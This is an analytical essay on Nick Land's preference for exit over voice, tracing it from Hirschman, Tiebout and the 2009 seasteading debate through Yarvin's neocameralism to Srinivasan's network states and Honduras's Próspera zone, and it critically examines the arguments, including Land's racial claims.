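# Nick Land's case for exit over voice, and its use in debates on network states and the control of AI

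## Exit and voice before Land

Nick Land is a British philosopher who made his name at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In his online essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), he argued that voters cannot repair democracy from within, and that people should be free to leave a government, as customers leave a shop, instead of having a say in running it. He envisioned governments as companies competing for residents, an idea he took from the American programmer and blogger Curtis Yarvin. The economist Albert Hirschman had called the two options, leaving and having a say, "exit" and "voice". *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) describes Land as obsessed with this distinction. Hirschman did not side with exit, and much of his work on the subject concerns the damage that easy exit can do.

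### Hirschman's model

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts from the point at which people notice that a firm, school, party or state they depend on is doing its work worse. Economists had mostly ignored this situation because they assumed that customers would go to a competitor and the bad firm would fail. Hirschman thought such lapses were common and often reparable, and he wanted to know what would push managers to repair them in time.

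Members of a declining organisation can respond with exit or voice. Exit means leaving, by buying elsewhere, resigning or emigrating. Voice means staying and trying to change the organisation, by anything "from faint grumbling to violent protest".

Managers learn different things from exit and voice. Exit reaches them as a fall in sales or membership. Leaving takes little effort and nobody else's cooperation, and managers who depend on the revenue cannot ignore the loss for long. But a manager who loses a tenth of the customers knows only that something is wrong and has to guess what. People who complain usually explain what has gone wrong, and sometimes how to fix it. Complaining takes time and nerve, often requires allies, and may not change anything.

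Exit also has to come at the right speed, fast enough to put pressure on managers but slow enough that the firm can reform before it goes bankrupt. Hirschman therefore thought a firm was best served by a mixture of alert customers, whose early departure warns managers of the problem, and inert ones, whose money pays for the recovery. Competition can even hide the problem. When several firms decline together, each gains its rivals' unhappy customers as it loses its own, so no manager sees sales fall.

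Loyalty, the third term of the title, is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit. A loyal member sees the decline as clearly as anyone but stays for a while in the hope of reversing it, which gives voice time to work. Managers also take a loyal member's threat to leave more seriously, since they know that such a member would not make it lightly.

Hirschman worried that exit can weaken voice. The members who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and would complain the loudest, but they are also the first to leave if a good alternative is available. He had seen something like this in Nigeria, where the railways performed badly despite competition from lorries, which economists would expect to discipline them. He argued that the most demanding shippers could switch to lorries, so the railway administrators lost their most troublesome critics, while public money covered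 the lost revenue.

In a hypothetical school of 100 families, the teaching of mathematics has got worse. The 20 most active families each complain five times a year and the other 80 each complain once every two years, so the head teacher hears 140 complaints a year. Then a better school opens nearby and the 20 active families move their children there. Enrolment falls by a fifth, but complaints fall by more than two thirds, to 40. If a representative 20 families had left instead (four active and 16 others), the head would still hear 112 complaints, and voice would have fallen only in proportion to enrolment. The harm therefore comes more from who leaves than from how many leave. If the school's budget depends on enrolment, the head has a reason to act but little information about what to do. If taxes fund the school whatever its enrolment, the head has neither the reason nor the information.

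Hirschman himself used schools as an example. He concluded that in such cases a tight monopoly may serve quality better than competition, because it keeps demanding parents in the school. He added that people cannot fully exit public goods, which they share whether or not they pay for them. Parents who move a child to a private school still live with the effects of the public school's decline, because it educates most of their neighbours.

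The option to exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint counts for more when the person making it could leave. The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder showed this with a small game in *Power and Politics* (2013). In the game, a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave, for a payoff of *E*; accept the loss, for a payoff of 0; or protest, which lowers the citizen's payoff by *c*. If the citizen protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the protest, and a citizen who is ignored then chooses whether to leave or stay. The government values the citizen's continued presence at *L*.

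The game is solved by working backwards from the last move. If *E* is below 0, the ignored citizen stays anyway, and the government keeps both the benefit and the citizen, worth 1 + *L*, so it has no reason to give way. If *E* is above 0, the ignored citizen leaves, and the government has to choose between keeping the benefit, worth 1, and keeping the citizen, worth *L*. It gives way only when *L* is greater than 1. Protest therefore works only for people who have somewhere better to go and whom the government values more than the benefit, and even they will protest first only if 1 − *c* is more than *E*. The result supports anyone who wants exit to be easier. But the game has one citizen, or a group that acts as one, so it leaves out what troubled Hirschman about the position of the 80 families after the 20 have gone.

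The book's subtitle refers to "firms, organizations, and states", but the step from firms to states was less secure than this suggests. The introduction to one of the book's chapters in *The Essential Hirschman*, a later collection of his essays, notes that most of the 1970 text dealt with consumers and that its implications for the state were unclear.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, East Germany seemed to confirm the model. People who disliked the regime could leave, or try to leave, for West Germany, and those who left were often the people who might have led an opposition. But in 1989 citizens fled in large numbers while mass demonstrations grew in the big cities, and the two together brought down the government. Hirschman (1993) returned to his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* to explain how exit and voice, which people had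 until then experienced mainly as alternatives, had come to reinforce each other.

The flight of so many neighbours and colleagues made discontent visible and alarmed those who wanted to remain, who went into the streets to demand a country worth staying in. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, others that they were staying, and in September a Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups were marching separately in Leipzig. The slogan "We're staying here" was more defiant than it sounds. Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 said it meant "we are staying although we don't like it" and "you won't get rid of us". Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the events closely, pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's model insofar as it treated exit and voice as rivals. Hirschman called Pollack's articles the most stimulating response he had met.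 Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) later developed a theory of how exit and voice affect collective action.

East Germany was an unusual case. Leaving was illegal for most people, so a mass departure was itself an act of defiance. Those who got out found a richer state next door that shared their language and treated them as citizens. Those who stayed and marched for a better East Germany did not get one, because the country merged into West Germany within a year. The episode shows that exit can set off voice, but it gives much less support to the idea that exit can replace voice, since people had been leaving for decades without bringing the government down.

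### Tiebout's towns

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), fourteen years before Hirschman's book, the economist Charles Tiebout described a world in which exit does replace voice. He wanted to know how a government can find out what people want from public services. If it asks what they would pay for a park, they have a reason to understate the sum, since they will enjoy the park anyway. Tiebout answered that people reveal their wishes when they choose where to live. If one town has high taxes and good schools and another has low taxes and few services, each household settles in the town that suits it best. Given enough towns, everybody gets something close to what they want without having to complain or win a vote.

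The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Households can move freely, and no job ties them to a place. Tiebout has them live on dividends.
- They know exactly what each town taxes and provides.
- There are a great many towns to choose from.
- What one town does has no effect on its neighbours.
- Each town has a best size, and towns below it try to attract residents.

Hirschman's difficulty cannot arise under these conditions. The 80 families who stayed at the declining school did so because they were slower to notice the decline or less able to move, and Tiebout assumes that no one has either problem. He also treats each town's mix of taxes and services as more or less fixed, so no town in the model declines and there is nothing for voice to repair. The model is a reasonable sketch of people choosing among the suburbs of one city. It fits countries less well, because they have border controls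 and different languages, there are only about two hundred of them, and their armies and pollution affect one another.

### The libertarian turn to exit

While writing the 1970 book, Hirschman had encountered a preference for exit in Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time. Friedman wanted the state to give parents vouchers so that they could express their views of a school directly, by withdrawing their children. Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Friedman's grandson Patri, a former Google software engineer, took the preference for exit much further.

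The April 2009 issue of Cato Unbound, the online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was about whether libertarians should keep trying to change policy or build new communities from scratch. In the lead essay, *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), Patri Friedman argued that political persuasion is an instinct left over from small tribes, where one person could change a decision by talking to a few dozen others, and that it achieves nothing in a country of millions. He cited a survey figure that put libertarians at no more than 16% of the population, and added that candidates who refuse to sell favours raise less money than those who sell them.

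His alternative was to treat government as an industry in which countries offer services to citizens. He argued that the industry works badly because all the land is taken, so a newcomer has to win a war, an election or a revolution to enter. Citizens are also locked in because moving is expensive and emotionally hard. Firms in such a market exploit their customers, so he proposed increasing competition through seasteading, the building of new city-states on platforms at sea. A platform is expensive, but cheaper than a war. Residents could also keep their homes when they left a country, because whole buildings could be detached and floated away.

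Friedman's seasteading plan is an engineering plan for meeting the assumptions of Tiebout's 1956 model. Detachable houses would let people move freely, and cheap platforms would make many towns possible. Friedman relies on exit to discipline governments, but he does not address Hirschman's concern about what happens to a place, whether a seastead or an ordinary country, once its most demanding citizens have left. He might answer that the rest could leave too. That depends on what a place at sea costs and on whether another city will let them dock, since the right to leave one state does not include a right to enter another.

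Friedman also discussed the Free State Project, a plan to move 20,000 libertarian activists to New Hampshire. By his count, 9,000 had signed up, 700 had moved, and they had elected four of the state's 400 representatives. Those who moved left one state to vote together in another, so they were using exit to gain voice. He thought this a low-risk, low-reward option, since most of the taxes and restrictions he objected to were federal.

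In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a key backer of Friedman's Seasteading Institute, wrote the sentence from the exchange that people still quote: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." His reasons were largely electoral. He argued that the financial crisis had led to more debt and more government, and that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. Libertarians should therefore look for an escape from politics in cyberspace, in outer space or on the oceans. After protests over the remark about women, he added that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone, but had little hope that voting would make things better. The essay expresses despair more successfully than it supports its conclusion. Libertarians' electoral defeats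 show that democracy frustrates libertarians, but they show that democracy is incompatible with freedom only if one already equates freedom with the libertarian programme.

Thiel was more careful about the means of escape. He warned that life online might be only an imaginary escape, and he did not expect people to settle space before the second half of the 21st century. He placed seasteading between the two and called it a realistic risk.

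The replies focused on the plan's weak point, its dependence on other people. Brian Doherty, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, noted in *The Many Paths to Libertarianism* (2009) that even a seastead needs the active agreement of its future residents. Friedman, who had dismissed advocacy as "an utter waste of time", then conceded in *The Importance and Limitations of Groundwork* (2009) that his institute had benefited enormously from decades of it. Outside the exchange, the law professor Ilya Somin warned that existing governments or the United Nations could use a treaty to justify suppressing a libertarian state on the high seas. Friedman himself had named interference by states and the sea as the two greatest risks. Somin also thought that Friedman underrated ordinary politics. In 2021 Smith and Burrows described the whole scheme as almost entirely impracticable.

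Land took up the principle but did not need the platforms. He quotes Friedman's view that free exit is "the only Universal Human Right", and Smith and Burrows record that both he and Yarvin direct their readers to Thiel's essay. In this case, the influence of the libertarians of 2009 on Land is documented.

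## Land's argument in "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land published *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) online in instalments, the first titled "Neo-reactionaries head for the exit". He begins with the libertarians of 2009, who in his view no longer cared whether voters listened to them. He expects "Voice-vs-Exit" to matter more than the older contest between equality and liberty. These are Hirschman's terms, but Land never names him and leaves out loyalty. He also narrows voice to democracy, in a tradition he traces to Rousseau, which treats the state as the expression of the people's will.

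### Why Land gives up on voice

Land takes his central argument, about incentives, from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. A hereditary king regards the country as his property, so he has a reason to keep it in good condition. An elected politician has the use of it for only a few years, and whatever is left unspent goes to successors, who are often opponents and will use it for their own ends. Suppose a government can spend 100 now or invest it so that the treasury holds 150 after the next election. If the government has an even chance of winning, waiting is worth only 75 to it, so it spends the money now, whereas an owner would wait because he would have the 150 either way.

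Land argues that voters make this worse because parties win elections mainly by buying votes, so a thrifty politician loses to a spendthrift one. He adds that voters don't learn from the results, because everyone shares the consequences of everyone else's choices: "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences." His example is Greece, where he argues that European monetary union kept interest rates low and so deprived Greeks of a warning about their debts. In his view, anyone who joins the public argument only adds to the demands on the state, so making oneself heard "means more politics". Hirschman thought that managers learn more from complaints than from departures, but Land thinks that political complaint obscures the information that prices and losses would otherwise provide.

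Many economists who have no objection to democracy would accept the milder claim that governments overspend before elections. But the incentive comes from insecure tenure, which has causes other than elections. A dictator who fears a coup has the same reason to take what he can while he can. Yarvin himself observed that Stalin had to murder to stay in power because any of the other old Bolsheviks could have replaced him. Land's stronger claim, that no democracy can reverse the growth of the state, is wrong as it stands. Swedish governments cut public spending from about two thirds of national income in 1993 to about half twenty years later, and the Social Democrats, who made many of the cuts, stayed in office until 2006.

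### A state with shareholders

Hoppe would replace the state with private law. Land sides with Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and thought this impossible. Yarvin argued that somebody always has final authority. If judges can overrule a government, then the judges are sovereign, and nothing obliges them to follow the constitution they interpret. Since he believed nobody could abolish or limit sovereign power, he wanted to give it an owner with a reason to use it well.

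He called the scheme neocameralism. The state becomes a company that owns a country. Investors trade its shares, each share carries one vote, and the shareholders elect a board that hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and have no vote. This deals with Hoppe's problem better than monarchy does. A shareholder who plans to sell next year still wants the country in good condition, because the share price depends on its expected future profits. Shareholders can also dismiss a bad chief executive more easily than subjects can dismiss a bad king.

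To get there, Land explains, reformers would have to give up the idea that the state belongs to its citizens. They would then trace who is paid for political favours, and how much, and give them shares in proportion to their real power. Voters worth bribing might get something too, though Land would value their portion "with appropriate derision". The exercise would reveal what Yarvin called the Cathedral, the universities, media and officials who he says rule democracies in practice. The Cathedral also helps to explain why Land expects nothing from debate. If the same institutions teach voters what to think and then carry out what voters ask for, an election cannot correct what they teach or what they do.

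Once ownership was settled, the company would run the country for long-term profit. Residents who disliked the result could notify customer service and, if that failed, go elsewhere. Land summarizes this as "No voice, free exit." The summary is not quite accurate, because a complaint to customer service is voice in Hirschman's sense, and neocameralism transfers the vote from residents to shareholders.

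A single company-state would be a monopoly, so exit requires many of them. In *Patchwork* (2008), Yarvin imagined tens or even hundreds of thousands of small sovereign companies, each governing its own territory "without regard to the residents' opinions". This is Tiebout's world of competing towns, except that each town has an owner and an army. Yarvin's example is San Francisco, whose owners would try to make it the most expensive city on the planet and would admit anyone who was not dangerous and could afford to live there. The text appears with many of Land's later posts in *Patchwork, A Reader*, an anthology by Cave Complex.

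### The table of regimes

Just before Part 4, Land prints a half-joking guide to modern regimes, in the order in which he expects one to follow another.

| Regime | Typical growth | Voice | Exit | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist tyranny | About 0% | Low | Low | It rediscovers markets |
| Authoritarian capitalism | 5–10% | Low | High | The Cathedral presses it to democratise |
| Social democracy | 0–3% | High | High | It can no longer put off its problems |
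| "Zombie apocalypse" | Not applicable | High, but useless | High, for those with fuel and gold | Unknown |

Land offers no data, names no countries or years, and does not explain how he scored exit. Even if his figures are right, they do not show that exit produces growth. Authoritarian capitalism and social democracy both score high on exit, so the difference in growth between them can only be evidence against voice. Communist tyranny and authoritarian capitalism do differ in exit, but they also differ in whether they have markets. Land himself says that communist tyranny turns into authoritarian capitalism by rediscovering markets, and he does not mention open borders.

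The gap in growth rates between authoritarian capitalism and social democracy also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that rich countries already use, and most social democracies are rich. In a note below the table, Land adds that the growth rates assume a "moderately competent population", and that a country without one goes straight to the apocalypse. Much of Part 4 is about which populations he thinks are competent.

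### White flight

Land's main example of exit in practice is white flight, the movement of white Americans from cities to suburbs. He calls it "all exit and no voice" and describes it as the spontaneous impulse of the dark enlightenment. He considers the families who left without arguing a more serious obstacle to progressive policy on race than conservative politicians, who argue against that policy and lose.

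He connects this to the case of John Derbyshire, a columnist whom the conservative magazine *National Review* dropped in 2012 after he published advice to his children that amounted to avoiding black people. Land summarizes the advice as "Don't argue, flee." He finds Derbyshire's wording menacing and agrees with critics that a statistic about a group is a poor substitute for knowing the person one has met. But he objects strongly to the idea that escape is itself racist.

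White flight always involved voice as well as exit. The families who moved voted in the suburbs, and the councils they elected used zoning to control who could follow them. Restrictive deeds and lending rules had already kept black families out of many of these places, so the freedom to leave was unequal from the start. Land treats the ruined city centre as the cause of the flight and has no proposal for the people who stayed. But the flight also made the centre worse by removing taxpayers and influential residents, much as in Hirschman's example of the declining school.

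Land also makes hereditarian claims about race and intelligence. He calls intelligence, as measured by IQ, the most troublesome part of "human bio-diversity", a phrase its users have for inherited differences between populations, including races. He attributes the safety of East Asian cities to heredity, culture or some mixture of the two. He also suggests that "dysgenic pressure" has left poor Southern whites near the bottom of the white IQ range. He relies largely on bloggers and presents no genetic data. A difference in average test scores between groups does not show a genetic cause, since the groups also differ in schooling, income and how others treat them. Land rejects white nationalism, but largely because he thinks it cannot win. He attributes Europe's success to weak ethnic solidarity, which nationalists would have to reverse.

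Critics have drawn different conclusions about exit from this. In a thesis on neoreactionary rhetoric, Zoda (2021) argues that the movement uses people's disaffection to serve "racial capitalist futures", including the right to exit. The blogger Xenogothic, who wanted a patchwork without Yarvin's politics, had already answered such criticism in *The Ethics of Exit* (2018), which argues that exit is often ethical, especially for minority communities. Xenogothic (2022) later decided that this attempt had been doomed because it took its lead from a neoreactionary obsession with exit and never got free of it.

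The incentive argument in Part 1 does not depend on any claim about race, so a reader can judge it without the racial chapters. Those chapters are harder to set aside when judging exit itself. Land calls them a digression, but they contain his only extended account of large numbers of people using exit against a policy they disliked.

### Secession and a new species

Land moves from families who leave a city to territories that leave a state. He takes from the writer James C. Bennett the idea that English-speaking peoples have tended to settle disagreements by separating. His list of exits includes the biblical Exodus, the American War of Independence and the escape of slaves by the Underground Railroad. Land argues that Martin Luther King's hope of integration does not belong on the list, because nobody can exit into acceptance or a fair share of prosperity. He is right, and this seriously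 limits what exit can do, since a right to leave is of little use to people who want others to let them in. Even for slaves, the Underground Railroad helped only a small minority, and it took an army and a constitutional amendment to free about four million people.

Land concludes that liberty has "no future in the Anglophone world outside the prospect of secession". He quotes Hoppe, who argues for secession as a strategy because a majority will never vote to give up what it gains from democracy, but a small territory might leave without having to persuade the majority.

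The Confederacy is the obvious difficulty for Land's argument, because its states left the Union to keep people who were not free to leave their owners. Land acknowledges that the Civil War set two kinds of freedom, emancipation and independence, against each other. He blames the outcome for the growth of central government, but he does not say how a future secession would avoid the same conflict. Neocameralism is meant to let individuals leave, while secession lets governments leave, and they may then use their independence to hold people in. In a later post Land calls exit "scale-free", meaning that it applies equally to a shopping trip, a secession or an escape into space. But secession, unlike walking out of a shop, can also take out people who did not choose to leave.

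In Part 4f, Land extends exit from politics to biology. He draws on John H. Campbell, a biologist who argued that most evolutionary change comes when small, isolated groups split off as new species. Campbell proposed that elites rewrite their own genes, because improving humanity as a whole would take too long. According to a summary that Land quotes, within ten generations these groups would be as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond apes. Land treats this as a wilder form of secession, though the people left behind would have no comparable exit. He also uses the idea in his sharpest reply to racial nationalists, who want their grandchildren to look like them, by telling them to expect "face tentacles".

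### Exit as anti-politics

Several of the essay's statements about exit are other people's words or Land's descriptions of their views. Land does not himself write that exit is the only legitimate politics, and the nearest phrase, "the only Universal Human Right", is Patri Friedman's. When Land writes that fleeing democracy "approaches an ultimate imperative", he is describing, with evident sympathy, what "hardcore neo-reactionaries" think. "No voice, free exit" is his own wording for Yarvin's plan. He speaks more directly for himself in the passages on debate, where he presents exit as a way out of politics. He understands politics as argument that aims at agreement, in which whoever controls the terms of agreement gets to rule. People who separate do not have to agree, so he calls their flight "anti-politics" or "sub-political".

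Land is more direct on the blog he conceived in 2013, which Passage Publishing has since published as the book *Xenosystems*. In the posts that Cave Complex reprints, he models exit on a commercial offer, which one can take or leave "(but don't haggle)". He says nobody "is owed a hearing". He argues that exit can work without people leaving, and he expects them to leave least where they are most free to go. He defends exit in an extreme form because he wants to silence voice to the same extent, and he warns that anyone who moderates the case for exit is making a case for voice.

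The game by Clark and the Golders supports the opposite conclusion, since a citizen in it who has somewhere better to go can bargain from a stronger position. Land also differs from Hirschman on loyalty, which he does discuss in these posts. He treats it as a business asset that a market can price, like attachment to a brand, rather than as a support for voice.

Land's examples do not fit his principle very well either. In 2014 he hoped that Scots would vote for independence, which would have been an exit achieved by voting. They voted to stay. The same year he quoted the French writer Pascal Bruckner, who reported that nearly two million citizens had left France in a decade. Land predicted that France would provide "an important demonstration" of what exit can do. More than ten years later, France is still a democracy with one of the largest public sectors in Europe. One country cannot settle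 the matter, but the Nigerian railways also lost their most demanding customers and carried on as before.

In another post, "The Deal", Land's hostility to politics applies only to public politics. "Politics happens in private", he writes in Cave Complex's selection, and he describes a bargain in which the people who control armed force stop defending the existing regime in return for shares in the new one. This is still a negotiation over who will rule, but Land excludes the public from it.

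### The missing guarantor

One objection is that the owners of a company-state can close the border once they have no voters, independent courts or binding constitution to answer to. Land said he had lost count of how often he had met this objection, and he answered it by quoting Yarvin.

Yarvin expected every resident to sign a contract that included the right to leave with their assets, but he admitted that residents could not enforce it. He argued that the owners' interest in profit would protect them, because a state that trapped its residents would lose tourists and immigrants, its land would fall in value, and its captives would work badly. He pointed to Korea, where the North was once the more industrial half and the South is now far richer. Land accepts that residents would have no other safeguard.

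The strength of this safeguard depends on how quickly a state declines after closing its border. Suppose a territory earns its owners 100 a year with the border open, and 150 in the first year after they close it, because residents who can't leave will put up with higher taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, the open territory is worth 2,100 today. If revenue after closure falls by 20% a year, the closed territory is worth only 630, so the owners leave the border open. If it falls by 2% a year, the closed territory is worth 2,250, so they close it. Revenue might fall at the faster rate in a city full of programmers, and at the slower rate in an oil field or a plantation.

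Competition between states is supposed to deter them from closing their borders, since residents and investors can choose a state with a better record. But the problem of entry that faced Friedman's seasteads remains, as Yarvin concedes in Cave Complex's anthology. He applies it to the poor of San Francisco, whose homes the owners would demolish, and recognizes that no other state would have a commercial reason to admit them. Competition also works only if bad states fail, and Land notes that driving a state into insolvency "is no easy thing". Elsewhere he trusts that rivals or invaders will eventually destroy badly run states, but a state can treat its residents terribly and still survive for a long time, as North Korea has.

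Yarvin could answer that North Korea has no shareholders. He also admits that no sovereign company of the kind he wants has ever existed, and that the nearest examples are the chartered companies of the colonial era. Land writes that he identifies more with one of these, the East India Company, than with the United Kingdom. The company had shareholders and governed Bengal for profit. It kept collecting land tax through the famine of 1770, in which at least a million people died.

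Yarvin's remaining safeguard is a secret key split among the shareholders. Enough of them would have to combine their pieces to authorise the chief executive, the officers below and finally each weapon. If the chief executive rebelled, the rebels' guns would stop firing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists three protections in Yarvin's early design: a ruler who never faces election, a board that can remove the ruler, and free movement between city-states. The weapon locks support the second by keeping managers obedient to owners, but they don't make owners keep their promise to residents.

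Yarvin's weapon locks could even leave residents worse off. He says loyal troops could defeat any disarmed "employees and/or residents" who turned against the shareholders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and a dictatorship that had kept its people from leaving fell within days. Under Yarvin's system, the soldiers' weapons would have stopped working when they changed sides.

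## Network states and private cities

In *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit* (2013), a talk to aspiring founders, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan urged the technology industry to build "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US". Land's essay had appeared a year earlier, but Srinivasan took the terms "voice" and "exit" from Hirschman, whom he named. He applied them to software, where voice means correcting shared code and exit means forking it, or making a separate copy to develop independently. He also gave the example of his father, who emigrated from India because he could not have fixed its economy by voting within his lifetime.

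Srinivasan divides loyalty into patriotism, which is voluntary, and "lock-in", the barriers that stop people from leaving. Hirschman saw some use in delaying people's exit, but Srinivasan wants technology to lower these barriers as far as possible.

Srinivasan's main example is Google. Its founders could have joined Microsoft, where two more employees among 26,000 would have changed little. They started their own company instead, and Microsoft then had to imitate them. But they had never worked at Microsoft, so they entered a market without exiting anything. Srinivasan uses "exit" for founding, competing and emigrating, and even for reading Reddit instead of watching television. This broad use hides the shortage of unclaimed land, which led Patri Friedman to propose settling the sea but which founders of software companies never face.

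Srinivasan was friendlier to voice than Land, and wanted Silicon Valley to answer its critics as well as leave them. He also argued that a successful experiment abroad "amplifies voice", because people who stay at home can ask their own government to copy it, just as they might ask it to copy Singapore's health system. Exit strengthens voice in Clark and the Golders' game because the citizen might leave, whereas in Srinivasan's argument it does so because someone else has left and produced a working example. Land wants neither effect, because he wants exit to silence voice. By 2021 Srinivasan had moved towards Land, at least in wording. *The Network State*, an essay from his site 1729, describes a network state as "a polity that prizes exit above voice".

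### Seven steps to a country

In his book *The Network State* (2022), Srinivasan sets out the route from a website to a country:

1. A founder starts an online community, or "startup society", and has legitimacy as long as people choose to follow.
2. The members organise as a "network union" that can act together for their benefit.
3. They meet in person and build an internal economy on a cryptocurrency.
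4. They pool money to buy flats, houses and eventually whole towns.
5. They link these places into a "network archipelago", which members enter with a digital passport.
6. They publish a census of their population, income and property on a blockchain, a shared ledger that outsiders can audit.
7. They negotiate recognition from at least one existing government, and then gradually more sovereignty.

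A religious order or a rich club could complete the first five steps under existing law. Only the seventh, diplomatic recognition, makes a state, and Srinivasan's case for it relies on an analogy with Bitcoin, which he says has become a national currency. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but it gave up no territory. A government that recognises a network state on its own soil loses land and taxpayers. It loses very little by recognising one elsewhere, but the members still live under the laws of the countries where their homes are.

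The plan resembles Land's, but it differs on most of the points that matter to a resident.

| | Land, following Yarvin | Srinivasan |
|---|---|---|
| Who may leave | Any resident, if another company-state will admit them | Any member; most would still have a home country to return to |
| Who rules those who stay | Shareholders, through a board and a chief executive | A founder whom members have chosen to follow |
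| Members' voice | None beyond customer service | Consent on joining; no vote required |
| Consent of existing states | Not needed: the territory secedes, or insiders trade the old regime for shares | Needed for the last step |

The book's formal definition calls for "a recognized founder" and "a consensual government limited by a social smart contract", meaning terms of membership that people sign digitally. An earlier *Summary* had "an agreed-upon leader" instead of a founder. Srinivasan argues that a community in which everyone has opted in has more consent behind it than a democracy in which 51% outvote the rest. That is fair when people join, but members who agreed on a diet or a tax rate will later disagree about a school or a drain, and their children will not have agreed to anything. Elections exist largely to settle such disagreements. Srinivasan contrasts his aligned communities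 with states that pack "millions of disputants in one place", and he relies on people leaving when they stop being aligned. This does not help those who stay, like the 80 families at Hirschman's declining school.

### Did Srinivasan draw on Land?

The strongest evidence of a link concerns Yarvin. According to Wikipedia, Srinivasan emailed him after the news site TechCrunch mentioned the 2013 talk in an article on Silicon Valley and the Dark Enlightenment. In the email, which the *New York Times* reported in 2021, Srinivasan suggested turning the movement's readers on a hostile reporter. He used Land's name for the movement, but TechCrunch had just used it too, so the email is evidence of contact with Yarvin and not that Srinivasan had read Land.

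The talk mentions neither man, but it does mention Hirschman and cites Thiel's interest in seasteading as a precedent. Friedman's venture fund, Pronomos Capital, has Thiel's backing and has since invested in all the major network-state projects, according to The Point, a magazine whose reporter attended Srinivasan's conference in Singapore in October 2025.

Another likely common source is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investor James Dale Davidson and the journalist William Rees-Mogg. They predicted that commerce would move online, where encryption would hide it from tax collectors, and that nation states would collapse as a result. Thiel has said that no book influenced him more, and Smith and Burrows read neoreaction as in many ways an update of it. China Heritage's *Contra Trump* compares Srinivasan's view of history with the book's. At the Singapore conference, the writer Tomas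 Pueyo made a very similar argument, that gunpowder had favoured large states and that the internet and cryptocurrency now weaken them. Srinivasan and Land could therefore have reached similar conclusions without either reading the other.

### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the project that has come closest to a private city, and it is older than Srinivasan's book. It grew out of the economist Paul Romer's proposal for charter cities, in which a poor country sets aside land for a new city with better rules. In 2011, Honduras amended its constitution to allow such zones.

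According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history hostile to the zones, opponents filed more than fifty constitutional challenges, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. In December Congress, under its president Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had opposed the law. A month later Congress amended the constitution again and created much the same zones under a new name, ZEDEs, the Spanish initials for "employment and economic development zones". Each could have its own taxes, customs, courts, labour rules and police. In thinly populated areas the government could create one without a local referendum. A committee appointed by the executive supervised them all.

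Próspera opened about seven years later. The company behind it, Honduras Próspera, belongs to the Venezuelan-American financier Erick Brimen's group and has received money from funds linked to Thiel and to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Residents sign a contract with the zone, and private arbitrators hear most disputes. The charter provides for a nine-member council, with five members elected and four appointed by the company. Passing a rule takes a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the elected members need at least one company appointee, and the appointees need at least two elected members. This gives residents more voice than Land would allow. The villagers of Crawfish Rock, next to the zone, have no vote on the council.

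The zones became a major issue in Honduras's 2021 election, and in April 2022 the new Congress unanimously repealed the law behind them. Próspera responded with a claim against the state at ICSID, the World Bank's court for disputes between investors and governments, arguing that Honduras had promised fifty years of legal stability. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of the country's annual GDP.

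The Supreme Court then went further than Congress. In September 2024, a majority of the judges ruled that the constitutional amendment and the ZEDE law were void from the beginning (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). They found that the zones violated unamendable articles of the constitution on territory, justice and economic planning.

El Mostrador reported in June 2026 that Próspera was still expanding on Roatán, although *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as "legally void". In September, Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor", and the attorney general responded with a criminal complaint against two men for treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). A day later, Próspera proposed talks with the state (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera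 propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

The arbitration also continues. Honduras left ICSID in 2024 but rejoined to win back foreign investment. Mason (2026), in *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, reported that its renewed membership took effect on 16 August. Quintero wrote that the tribunal planned to inspect the investments on Roatán and the mainland in October.

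In Yarvin's patchwork, only the owners' interest in profit would protect residents. Próspera's investors can turn to a court that states created by treaty. The court protects the company if Honduran voters change their minds, but it does not protect residents from the company.

### Malaysia, Nevis and the United States

Srinivasan's project is much smaller. In September 2024 he moved 128 students of his Network School into a disused hotel in Forest City, on a man-made island in Malaysia about an hour from Singapore. The Point reports that hundreds more followed. Developers had planned the city for 700,000 people, but by 2025 only about 10,000 had moved there. To rescue it, the Malaysian government made it a special financial zone with a corporate tax rate of 5%. The students live under Malaysian law, so the school has reached the fourth of Srinivasan's seven steps, or perhaps only the third,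 because it does not own its building.

According to the same report, mould appeared in rooms at the school, and some people alleged that Srinivasan made students sign non-disclosure agreements instead of dealing with it, and that dissenters had to leave. He did not respond to the magazine's questions. The remaining students could "leave as friends" or "double opt in" by volunteering for his new development company. If this account is right, Srinivasan gave his students little more than the choice Land recommends, which is to accept what is offered or leave.

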